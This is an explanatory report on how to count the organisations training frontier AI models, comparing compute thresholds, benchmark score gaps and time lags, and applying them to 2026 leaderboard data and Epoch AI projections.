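# Tracking how many developers operate at the frontier of AI capability

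## What a count of frontier developers can and cannot show

Frontier AI developers are the organisations that train the most capable general-purpose AI systems. There are few of them; two lists from 2026 name five and seven. Governments write laws about them, lenders finance them and safety researchers plan around them, so people watch their number closely, especially when a shock such as a funding freeze or an export ban threatens to lower it. Such a shock can reduce the number of developers, slow the improvement of AI systems, or both. A count of developers directly measures only the first effect.

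### Frontier models, training compute and benchmarks

In everyday usage, a frontier model is one of the best current AI models. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, listed seven in May 2026, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. The term has no settled technical meaning. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) describes four competing uses: a model that matches or exceeds the best of today's, a model capable enough to put the public at severe risk, a model whose training passed a legal threshold of computation, and hype that distracts from present harms. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability, with no fixed threshold and a boundary that moves with the technology.

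A count works best when it defines the frontier by capability at a given date. The frontier is then the best general AI capability that any released model has shown at that date, and a frontier developer is an organisation that trains its own models at or near that level, under a stated rule for what "near" means. The definition covers only released models because outsiders know little about systems that companies run only internally, a gap that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes.

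Training turns data into a model. Developers first pre-train the model by exposing it to billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They then refine it in post-training, for instance by rewarding good answers. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the whole process, which Sexton compares to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. FLOP is easily confused with FLOPS, or operations per second, which measures a chip's speed.

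The threshold is 10^25 FLOP in European Union law and 10^26 in California's, and the largest training runs of 2025 probably exceeded the higher figure, according to Inside Privacy. A chip performing 10^15 operations per second would take about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 operations, while 100,000 such chips running continuously would take just under twelve days.

Compute is an input, so researchers use benchmarks to measure what a model can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, given to many models so that the results are comparable. A leaderboard ranks models by these scores, or by contests in which people choose between two models' answers. A capability index combines each model's results on many benchmarks into a single estimated score. The pace of the frontier is how many points the best index score rises in a year. Benchmark scores inflate when the questions leak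 into the training data, and a test that every leading model passes no longer separates them. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI, found the leading models "nearly indistinguishable".

### Why so few organisations compete

High costs keep the number of frontier developers small. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Staying at the frontier costs far more than developing one such system. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's computing power, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went to scaling experiments, synthetic data and basic research.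 A newcomer has to pay for such research as well as the final training run, unless it can learn from others what works.

The sums have since grown quickly. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. It also estimates the computing capacity of five developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI). At the end of 2025, the smallest of the five used the equivalent of about 600,000 Nvidia H100 chips and the largest about 1.7 million. Sexton's list includes these five plus Mistral and DeepSeek, and the two counts differ only because they use different rules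 for inclusion.

Two of the five belong to Google and Meta, which have enormous chip fleets of their own. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent it from cloud companies. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put those companies' capital spending on AI at nearly $700 billion for the year. The renters depend heavily on outside capital. *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic made an operating loss of $8.06 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.6 billion, and had promised $518 billion in future computing and infrastructure payments. A month later, *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a commentary on the company's public filing, put its commitments at about $800 billion, though by then its revenue had overtaken its compute bill. Epoch AI examined whether finance will limit the growth of compute and found that the largest labs were planning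 infrastructure that would cost far more than their profits and possibly more than they can raise. A financial shock could therefore plausibly remove a developer, and it would probably hurt the renters more than the two labs with rich parents.

Developers can approach the frontier more cheaply through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Distillation spreads capability quickly, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that it cannot directly advance the best models, because the teacher must already exist. Developers who catch up this way can therefore raise the count while adding little to the pace of progress at the frontier.

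### Two outcomes, four cases

In a slowdown, the frontier advances more slowly than it would have without the shock. In a consolidation, the number of independently controlled frontier developers falls. Either can happen without the other, so there are four possible cases.

A count of frontier developers can show consolidation, but even an accurate count can't show whether progress in AI capability has slowed. If there are six developers at the frontier and all of them slow down together, the count stays at six, just as it would if nothing had changed. If two fall behind, the count drops to four, whether the remaining four keep their pace or slow down too.

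Each case has a plausible counterpart in AI. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI, so an interruption there would slow every developer at once but might eliminate none. Consolidation without a slowdown is most likely when a departing developer's chips stay in use. SpaceX already rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, and developers could bid for plenty of other hardware, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together accounted for only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A long freeze in lending could cause both consolidation and a slowdown if the weakest developer ran out of cash and the strongest postponed their largest training runs. A fall in share prices might cause neither if the companies had already raised their money and installed their chips.

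To illustrate the difficulty with invented numbers, suppose six developers are at the frontier, and the best score on a capability index rose by 12 points in the year before a shock and would have kept rising at that rate without the shock.

| | Year before the shock | Year after: two developers sell to rivals | Year after: all six postpone their largest runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers at year's end | 6 | 4 | 6 |
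| Best score, start and end of year | 138, 150 | 150, 162 | 150, 156 |
| Pace, points per year | 12 | 12 | 6 |

In the middle column, the number of developers falls by a third, but the frontier advances as far as before. In the last column, the frontier advances half as fast with no change in the number of developers. An observer who saw only the count in the top row would worry about progress in the middle column and miss the slowdown in the last.

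Much depends on the condition "would have gone on rising at that rate". If the pace would have climbed to 18 points a year without the shock, then 12 points after it is a slowdown, even though the measured pace was the same as the year before. Nobody can observe the year without the shock, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats a plateau, a slower rise, a steady rise and a dramatic acceleration as all plausible by 2030, so any baseline is open to dispute. A count of developers has its own problems, but once the counting rule is fixed, the number before the shock is at least a matter of record.

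Data on models, if not on developers, already show a similar divergence. Stanford HAI found that fewer notable models came out in 2025 than in 2024, and that frontier systems were increasingly concentrated in a few organisations. Over the same year, performance on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, rose from 60% of the human baseline to nearly 100%, and the survey concluded overall that capability was accelerating. The number of releases would have been a misleading measure of progress, since it fell while capability rose.

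The number of frontier developers may still affect the pace of progress. Fewer rivals may mean less pressure to release and fewer separate lines of research, which would slow progress. But a merger may also let two developers combine their chips for one larger training run, which would speed it up. Because these effects oppose each other, a fall in the count is poor evidence about the pace, which has to be measured directly.

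### Who wants the answer

Regulators need to tell a slowdown from a consolidation because their rules must cover the right companies. Three US states and the European Union now have statutes on the most capable models, according to the Center for Data Innovation. In California, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, and the strictest duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions so that they still fit developers at the frontier. If there were only a slowdown, a threshold would probably remain suitable for longer, and the department could recommend leaving it in place. If there were only a consolidation, regulators would have fewer companies at the very top to inspect, but the best models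 would keep outgrowing the threshold as fast as before. Regulators would then face the choice Epoch AI describes between coping with a large number of qualifying models and raising the threshold.

For competition authorities, consolidation is the main concern. It would give them reason to examine mergers, including whether a developer that sold itself would otherwise have closed. They would also have reason to examine ties short of merger. Google, for example, competes with Anthropic but has invested billions in it and supplies much of its computing. If there were a slowdown with all six developers still in place, authorities would have no merger to review. It would be useful for them to find the cause, because a shortage of chips calls for a different response from an agreement among rivals to hold back.

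Safety planners care about both consolidation and slowdown, for different reasons. The number of developers determines how many parties have to agree on safety measures. In September 2026 six companies signed a White House accord on AI safety that relies largely on self-policing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, named them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, which is best known as a chip maker. Mistral and DeepSeek, both on Sexton's list, are not among them. Consolidation could make such a pact easier to complete, but it would also make each remaining company's failures matter more. Only a slowdown would give more time to test one generation of models before the next arrives. If planners mistook a fall from six developers to four for a slowdown and lengthened the testing schedule, the next models would arrive before the tests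 were ready.

Investors are relying on future revenue to cover hundreds of billions of dollars in computing contracts. If progress slows, that revenue may come late for every developer at once, and a lender would want to reduce exposure to the whole group. If developers disappear while progress continues, the survivors may pick up their customers, so a shareholder would want to know which companies will survive. Suppliers face a different risk, because a cloud company can lose a large customer when developers consolidate, even if total demand for AI is growing.

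### Three families of indicator

Most attempts to track the number of frontier developers use one of three kinds of evidence. The first is the number of organisations that have trained a model using more than a given amount of compute, measured in FLOP. The second is the gap on leaderboards between each developer's best model and the leader's. The third is the record of mergers, exits and entries, which shows who controls each developer and who has started or stopped training their own models.

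None of them directly measures how fast the frontier is advancing. A compute threshold registers the size of training runs, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that since January 2025 gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. Capability can therefore rise faster than the size of the runs would suggest. A leaderboard gap is the difference between two scores, so the gap in points can stay the same even if every developer's rate of progress halves at the same moment. A record of mergers contains no scores. Measuring the pace requires a separate series of the best score at each date, and both that series and the count are needed to tell which of the four cases a shock has produced.

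## Deciding which organisations count

A count of frontier developers depends on what kinds of organisation are eligible, whether they must train their own models, and how close they must come to the best model. People who keep such lists often leave these choices open. Epoch AI's database of AI companies covers firms for which training models is a core part of the business, but it has "no formal criteria for selection", and it omits the Chinese group Alibaba because data are scarce. This is fine for a database, but a count used to detect change needs written rules, because otherwise a change in the list-keeper's judgement can change the number.

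### What to count

The unit of counting could be a laboratory, a company or a controlling group. Google ran two AI laboratories, DeepMind and Google Brain, until it merged them in 2023. A count of laboratories would have fallen by one, although the same owner still controlled the researchers and the chips. A count of companies can go wrong too. When xAI merged into SpaceX, a list of company names might have shown an exit and an entry, although it was the same developer under a new owner.

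The controlling group is the best unit to count, because consolidation means fewer groups with independent control. A minority stake doesn't turn two groups into one, so Google and Anthropic count separately despite Google's investment.

The developer should also train its own base model, the model that pre-training produces. GitHub's Copilot Fusion, for example, passes coding work between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), put it only two points below Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding index. A rule based only on scores would admit GitHub, which would have nothing to offer if its two suppliers cut it off. The same reasoning excludes a company that downloads and refines someone else's model. Distillation is a harder case, but a developer that pre-trains its own base model and then trains it on a rival's outputs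 should count, because it could continue without the rival, though probably more slowly.

The count also depends on what "released" means. Google first offered Gemini 4 Carbon, its strongest model in October 2026, only to selected users. Requiring public access would have kept Google off the list for longer, even though outsiders had already measured what the model could do. It makes more sense to count any model that an independent tester has scored, and to note when access is limited.

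### Four rules for nearness

A fixed threshold counts any developer that has trained a model with more than a set amount of compute, such as 10^26 FLOP. This suits legislation because a company can tell from its own records whether it has crossed the threshold, and a rival's new release can't change the answer. But a developer that crosses the threshold stays on the list permanently. One that trained a single huge model in 2025 and then stopped would still be counted in 2030, so the count can keep rising while fewer developers compete at the frontier.

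With a moving threshold, such as one tenth of the largest training run so far, developers that stop scaling up eventually drop out of the count. But the count then depends heavily on one model, whose developer may not publish its training compute. Suppose the largest run is 5 × 10^26 FLOP and several rivals have reached 4 × 10^26. If the leader then trains a model with 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold rises from 5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26, and all of those rivals drop out at once.

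Under a maximum score gap, a developer counts if its best model is within, say, five points of the leader's on a chosen capability index. This rule measures capability directly, and anyone with the current table of scores can apply it in a minute.

A maximum lag expresses that gap in time. On 7 June 2026, MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index*, a copy of the Artificial Analysis table, listed Alibaba's best model at 56.6 points and the leader, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, at 61.4. The frontier had first reached Alibaba's level in February, when Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took the lead with 57 points, four ahead of its nearest rival (The Decoder, *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). Alibaba was therefore 4.8 points, or roughly three and a half months, behind. Months are easier to interpret than points and don't depend on how an index spaces its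 scores, but measuring a lag in months requires a long record of scores on a single scale. Artificial Analysis began a single-scale record in October 2026 with the Progress Index, which it describes in *AI Trends* as a statistical estimate of general capability across all its tests.

The gap and lag rules respond in opposite ways when the pace of the frontier changes. Suppose the frontier rises by 12 points a year and a developer stays four points behind. Its lag is four months, so it passes a six-month rule. If the pace halves and the developer still trails by four points, its lag grows to eight months and it fails. Under a lag rule, then, a slowdown alone can look like consolidation. Under a gap rule, a speed-up can have the same effect. A developer that stays four months behind trails by four points at the original pace but by eight if the pace doubles, which puts it outside a five-point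 band. The gap rule is safer for studying a shock, because a shock is more likely to slow the frontier than to speed it up.

### The roster in autumn 2026

On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of its Intelligence Index, which combines nine benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 57 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 50. Two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, were at the frontier if it includes every developer with a model five points or less behind the top score.

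The count rose to three a day later, on 28 October, when Gemini 4 Carbon took first place with 59. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, according to Voss's *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives its score as 65, which left OpenAI eight points behind and outside the band. OpenAI returned to the band on 17 November with GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored five points higher than its predecessor, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). A day later, Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) put Google's newest model at 61.

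| Date, 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Developers within five points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 October | 58 | 57 | 50 | 2 |
| 28 October | 58 | 57 | 59 | 3 |
| 9 November | 65 | 57 | 60 | 2 |
| 17 November | 65 | 62 | 60 | 3 |
| 18 November | 65 | 62 | 61 | 3 |

The count changed three times in three weeks, and the two developers inside the band on 9 November were not the same two as on 27 October. OpenAI was only about two months behind when the gap rule dropped it, since GPT-6 Astra had tied for the lead on 9 September (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Google's place on 9 November is uncertain because the published scores are whole numbers, so a published gap of five points can be anything from four to six. LLMBase's *AI Model Ranking (LLM Leaderboard)* shows decimals and lists Carbon at 59.4. A ten-point band would have kept all three developers inside on every date in the table.

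Five other developers might belong on the list, but none was within the five-point band on any of these dates. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 46. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) gives 44 for Meta's Muse Wonder and 33 for the best recent model from DeepSeek, another Chinese company. SpaceXAI and Alibaba scored at most 50 in late October, because only Anthropic and OpenAI had models that scored above Gemini 4 Argon.

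The compute rules give a longer list. The smallest of the five fleets in Epoch AI's estimates, about 600,000 H100s, could reach the fixed threshold of 10^26 operations in about six days with each chip running at a third of its full speed of roughly 10^15 operations per second, so all five developers had the capacity to cross it. The smallest fleet was also about 35% of the size of the largest. If each developer devoted the same share of its chips to one run for the same length of time, all five would also clear a threshold of one tenth of the largest run. Only estimates of individual models can show whether such runs took place, or whether the three Chinese developers meet either threshold.

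The previous version of the index, 4.3, helps in applying the lag rule to Meta and Moonshot. *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) reports that Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on that version. The frontier first reached that score in September, so Meta was about two months behind in mid-November. Moonshot, a point lower, was perhaps three months behind. SpaceXAI had been two points behind the leader in August and was probably still within six months of the frontier.

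| Rule | Roster on 18 November 2026 | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold, 10^26 FLOP | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, judging by capacity; Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot unsettled | 5 to 8 |
| Moving threshold, one tenth of the largest run | The same five, judging by capacity; the same three unsettled | 5 to 8 |
| Score gap of five points | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | 3 |
| Lag of six months | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Moonshot and OpenAI; SpaceXAI probably; Alibaba and DeepSeek unsettled | 5 to 8 |

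The three rules with a count of "5 to 8" select different sets of five organisations. The lag roster is based on what a model can do, regardless of what the developer spent on training, so it includes Moonshot. SpaceXAI and Meta are on the compute rosters because of their chips, even if their models score poorly.

The choice of index matters about as much as the choice of rule. Just before the change to version 5, Anthropic stood at 58, Meta at 56, Moonshot at 55, and OpenAI and Google at 53 each, so at least five developers were within five points. The new version cut that to two overnight, although no developer had released or withdrawn a model. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* stores the date of every snapshot and checks the index version before updating a score. A roster should record both the date and the version, and name its index in advance. *Google prend la tête, un seul classement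 ne suffit plus* (Souissi, 2026) found GPT-6 Astra third on the Artificial Analysis index but 36th on Arena, a leaderboard based on blind votes. Muse Wonder was eighth on the Artificial Analysis index and third on Arena. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra ahead of Fable 5.2 on GDPx, a benchmark of professional work in fields such as chip design and finance.

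### Developers that fell behind and came back

OpenAI's eight days outside the band were an accident of release dates. Other developers have stayed away for months and then come back.

In February 2026 no xAI model was among the top five on the index, which put the company at least seven points behind the leader. In June its best model, Grok 4.3, was eight points behind. Grok 4.5 followed in early July, and in August Grok 4.6 scored 61, up 5 points on Grok 4.5 and 23 on Grok 4.3. The leader, Claude Opus 5, scored 63. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) ranked Grok 4.6 level with OpenAI's best model and behind only Anthropic's. By 9 September GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 shared the lead, six points above the OpenAI model that Grok 4.6 had matched, so under the gap rule SpaceXAI was probably outside the band again within a month.

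Meta was outside the band for longer. Its Llama 4 models disappointed when they came out in April 2025, and Meta didn't release the first of its Muse models until about a year later. By 2 September 2026 it had released four versions of Muse Spark in five months. The latest scored 62 and came third overall, behind two Claude models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). Only Meta's partners could use it, however. In October Muse Wonder Full was second only to Claude Opus 5.5 on version 4.3 of the index, but Meta was outside the band again after version 5 came out.

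Even Google dropped out of the frontier for a while. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) described its flagship as "still nowhere to be seen" in early September and reported that Google had moved researchers and computing power towards coding during the year. Until the end of that month, Google's best model was Gemini 3.8 Flash, from its cheaper line. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) placed that model 12 points below GPT-6 Astra. Argon was Google's first model above the Flash class in more than seven months, and four weeks after Argon's release, Google led the index. An observer who removed Google from the count in mid-September would have dropped one of the world's best-funded developers shortly before it took first place.

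### How long to wait

A developer's best score changes only when it releases something, so rivals can overtake it between releases. A low score may mean that the developer has given up or that its next model is a few weeks from release, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone. A single high score can also mislead, because it can depend on the mix of benchmarks. Moonshot, for example, was 3 points behind the leader on version 4.3 and 12 behind on version 5.

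A workable rule is to check scores once a quarter, remove a developer after two consecutive quarters outside the five-point band, and admit or readmit one after two consecutive quarters inside it. A developer that is sold, closes or announces that it will stop training frontier models should leave the count at once, whatever its scores.

| Reading, 2026 | Leader | Within five points |
|---|---|---|
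| February | Google, 57 | Google, Anthropic |
| 7 June | Anthropic, 61.4 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba |
| 12 August | Anthropic, 63 | Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Moonshot |
| 18 November | Anthropic, 65 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google |

These readings come from different versions of the index, so only the gaps within each row are comparable, and the August row may omit a developer that was near the cutoff. Even so, the group's membership is clearly unstable. The count is four in both June and August, but half the developers are different, and only Anthropic appears in all four rows.

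This example applies the waiting rule starting with the five developers whose capacity Epoch AI estimates. OpenAI misses the February reading by a point but is back inside in June, and Google may miss August but is inside in November, so both stay. Meta and SpaceXAI are outside in both February and June, so the count falls from five to three. It stays at three through late October and November, while the count without a waiting period goes from two to three, back to two and up to three again. The only doubtful case is Alibaba, which was inside in June and would make a fourth if its summer model, Qwen3.8 Max, was within five points of the lead in August. If a single reading were enough for admission, SpaceXAI and Moonshot would also count in November because they were inside in August.

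A two-quarter wait before removal is a compromise. The rule drops SpaceXAI in June, two months before Grok 4.6, which looks like a mistake in hindsight. A third quarter would have avoided it but would also delay removing developers that had given up. One quarter would be too short, because Google could have missed a September reading and led the index in October. Meta would have been removed under any of these periods, since it was absent for about a year. To limit the damage from a wrong removal, the record should give the reason for each departure, so that readers can distinguish a developer that scored poorly but kept all its chips from one that sold them.

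## Counting developers above a compute threshold

Under a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the roster for November 2026 had five to eight developers. The range was wide because few developers publish the size of their training runs, so outsiders have to estimate it. They can work from the model's size and data, from the chips and time that training took, or from benchmark scores. Benchmark scores give the least accurate estimates, but for many leading models they are all that outsiders have.

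### Estimating the size of a training run

A language model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Processing one token takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. In training, a backward pass then computes how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more FLOP per parameter. Training compute is therefore about 6 × parameters × tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

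Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only part of the network. For these models, Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its model database, counts only the parameters active for a given token. This can determine whether a model exceeds a threshold. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25, but mistakenly counting all the parameters would give 6.0 × 10^25.

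If the parameters or data are secret, an analyst can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the training time, each chip's peak speed and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Utilisation in large runs is typically 30% to 50%, because chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other. OpenAI reported that training iGPT-L, a version of its 2020 image model ImageGPT, took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on one Nvidia V100 chip. At 125 trillion operations per second and an assumed utilisation of 30%, that comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers, so guessing the wrong number format makes the estimate wrong by a factor of two.

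Developers can estimate their compute more easily because they have their own logs. *Thomson* (2026), which describes a family of language models, applies the EU's official version of both methods. The largest model used about 88,000 chip-hours on Nvidia B200s, or an estimated 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Even if every chip had run at full speed throughout, the total would have been 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP, a fourteenth of the EU threshold, so the developer could rule out crossing it without knowing the utilisation.

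In the benchmark method, Epoch AI takes models whose training compute is known and, for each benchmark, fits an S-shaped curve relating their scores to their compute. For a model whose compute is unknown, it uses each curve to find the compute that matches the model's score, then takes the median. To check the method, Epoch AI left out models with known compute and estimated their compute as if it were unknown. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0.

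An error of that size can put a developer on the wrong side of a compute threshold. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the benchmark method estimated 1.5 × 10^25, which would have wrongly placed Alibaba above the EU threshold. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. The method is likely to overestimate compute whenever a developer gets more capability out of each operation than the reference models did. For the same reason, it tends to overestimate newer models, and Epoch AI declined to use it for Gemini 2.0 Pro. Epoch AI also left out reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which do extra computation when they answer.

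Benchmark-based compute estimates are capability scores converted into FLOP. If a list of developers above a compute threshold relies on these estimates, its agreement with a capability leaderboard is not independent evidence.

Epoch AI's guide gives each estimate a 90% range, which extends by a factor of 3 either way when the main details are public, 10 when some are ambiguous and 31 when the estimate is speculative. Its example of a speculative estimate is the one for GPT-4, which Epoch based on second-hand reports. The central figure is 2.1 × 10^25, and the range runs from about 7 × 10^23, far below the EU threshold, to 6.5 × 10^26, far above California's.

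### From 33 models to 12 developers

Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP had 33 entries in mid-2025. To compile it, researchers checked recent releases from companies with enough hardware, models with high leaderboard scores, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Twelve developers trained the models on the list.

| Developer | Models listed | Largest estimate, FLOP | Basis of that estimate |
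|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores |
| Google | 6 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores and hardware |
| Anthropic | 5 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Comparison with earlier models |
| xAI | 2 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Hardware and time |
| Meta | 2 | 5.2 × 10^25 | Parameters and data |
| Zhipu | 2 | 3.6 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores |
| Mistral | 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Hardware and benchmark scores |
| Inflection | 2 | 1.0 × 10^25 | Developer's own figure |
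| ByteDance | 1 | 2.5 × 10^25 | Parameters and data |
| Nvidia | 1 | 1.8 × 10^25 | Parameters and data |
| Huawei | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 | Parameters and data |
| Saudi Aramco | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 | Parameters and data |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19 of the 33 models, so the number of models is a poor guide to the number of developers. The count of developers is sensitive to the threshold. Five of the 12 developers have no estimate above 2.2 × 10^25, so a threshold slightly more than twice as high would leave seven. Only xAI and Anthropic have an estimate above California's threshold of 10^26, and Epoch AI labels Anthropic's as speculative. Several of the strongest models on the list, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no numerical estimate.

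Epoch AI identified 22 more models that are probably below 10^25 but that it could not confidently rule out. The true count of developers could therefore be higher than 12, but by fewer than 22, because some of these models come from developers already on the list. For example, including the video generator Kling would add its maker, Kuaishou, but including Seedance, another video generator, would not change the count because its maker, ByteDance, is already on the list.

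The list of developers above the compute threshold is a flawed measure of who is at the frontier, because developers that cross a fixed threshold stay on the list permanently. It still includes Inflection, which stopped competing at the frontier in 2024, when Microsoft hired most of its staff. Counting only developers that trained a model above the threshold in the past year would fix this, but it requires estimating the compute used to train each year's new models.

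The list also omits DeepSeek and Alibaba. That follows its rule if their models used less than 10^25 FLOP, as DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5 72B did. But Alibaba was within five points of the leader in June 2026, and DeepSeek is one of the seven developers on Sexton's list. Both are known for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) described open-weight models like DeepSeek's as "not too far behind in quality", and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months. DeepSeek has since slipped, scoring 33 in November against Anthropic's 65. Even so, the count is a poor guide to who competes at the frontier, because it includes the oil company Saudi Aramco and leaves out Alibaba.

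### Why a fixed threshold hides a slowdown

As chips get cheaper and budgets grow, more developers can afford any given amount of compute. In 2020 only two models had used more than 10^23 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models*. By May 2025 there were at least 324.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected how quickly the number of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would grow. The projection first estimates the largest training run in each year from investment, chip prices and training time. It then assumes that the compute used for other models will be distributed below that maximum much as it has been since 2010. It covers only notable models, such as those that set records or attract many users or citations. A model is near the frontier if it uses more than a tenth as much compute as the largest run.

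| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | Models near the frontier in 2030 | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 3 | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 11 | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 56 | about 80 | 528 |

In the conservative scenario, AI progress disappoints. Developers finish the clusters they are already building, but investment then levels off. This would be a severe shock, as training runs would grow more slowly and only one or two developers would keep spending at the highest level. The number of models above 10^26 FLOP still rises about sixfold in three years. Chips improve, so a flat budget buys more computation every year, and developers well behind the leaders eventually reach 10^26 too.

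The count rises more slowly than in the median scenario, but an observer could detect the slowdown from this shortfall only if they were confident that the count would otherwise have reached 235. Epoch AI considered anything from 61 to 528 plausible. Its sensitivity analysis also shows that the projected count depends heavily on how many models are near the largest run in the early years, but hardly at all by 2030, because most models above 10^26 are by then far behind the frontier. A fixed threshold therefore becomes less informative about the leading developers over time.

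A fixed threshold is more useful for recording when the first model crosses it. In the same projection, the first model above 10^28 FLOP appears in 2027 in the aggressive scenario, 2028 in the median one and 2029 in the conservative one. The first crossings of a series of thresholds, each ten times the last, would therefore show whether the largest runs were growing more slowly. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports fivefold growth a year since 2020, and at that rate each step should take about 17 months.

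Real crossings are less regular, and their dates alone can understate how fast compute is growing. GPT-4 passed 10^25 FLOP in March 2023, and Grok 3 passed 10^26 in February 2025, 23 months later. By Epoch AI's estimates, Grok 3 used about 22 times as much compute as GPT-4, which is growth of almost exactly fivefold a year. The size of the largest run is therefore worth recording along with the date, though the series still measures an input rather than capability.

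### Moving thresholds

A threshold tied to the largest training run avoids the steady build-up. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast both kinds of count. They projected that the world's total AI compute would grow about 4.1-fold a year and assumed that 30% to 40% of it would go to training models for release. They then divided that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts.

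| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models above 10^25 FLOP by year's end | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 |
| All models above 10^26 FLOP by year's end | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 |
| New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

The last row barely changes because the threshold rises along with the training runs. That makes it better for spotting consolidation, since a fall would depart from the forecast trend. Even so, a drop from 15 to 8 would be well within normal variation. The 90% range for 2028 runs from 7 to 35, and the actual number was 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. The forecast also counts models rather than developers, and 15 models could come from 15 developers or from three.

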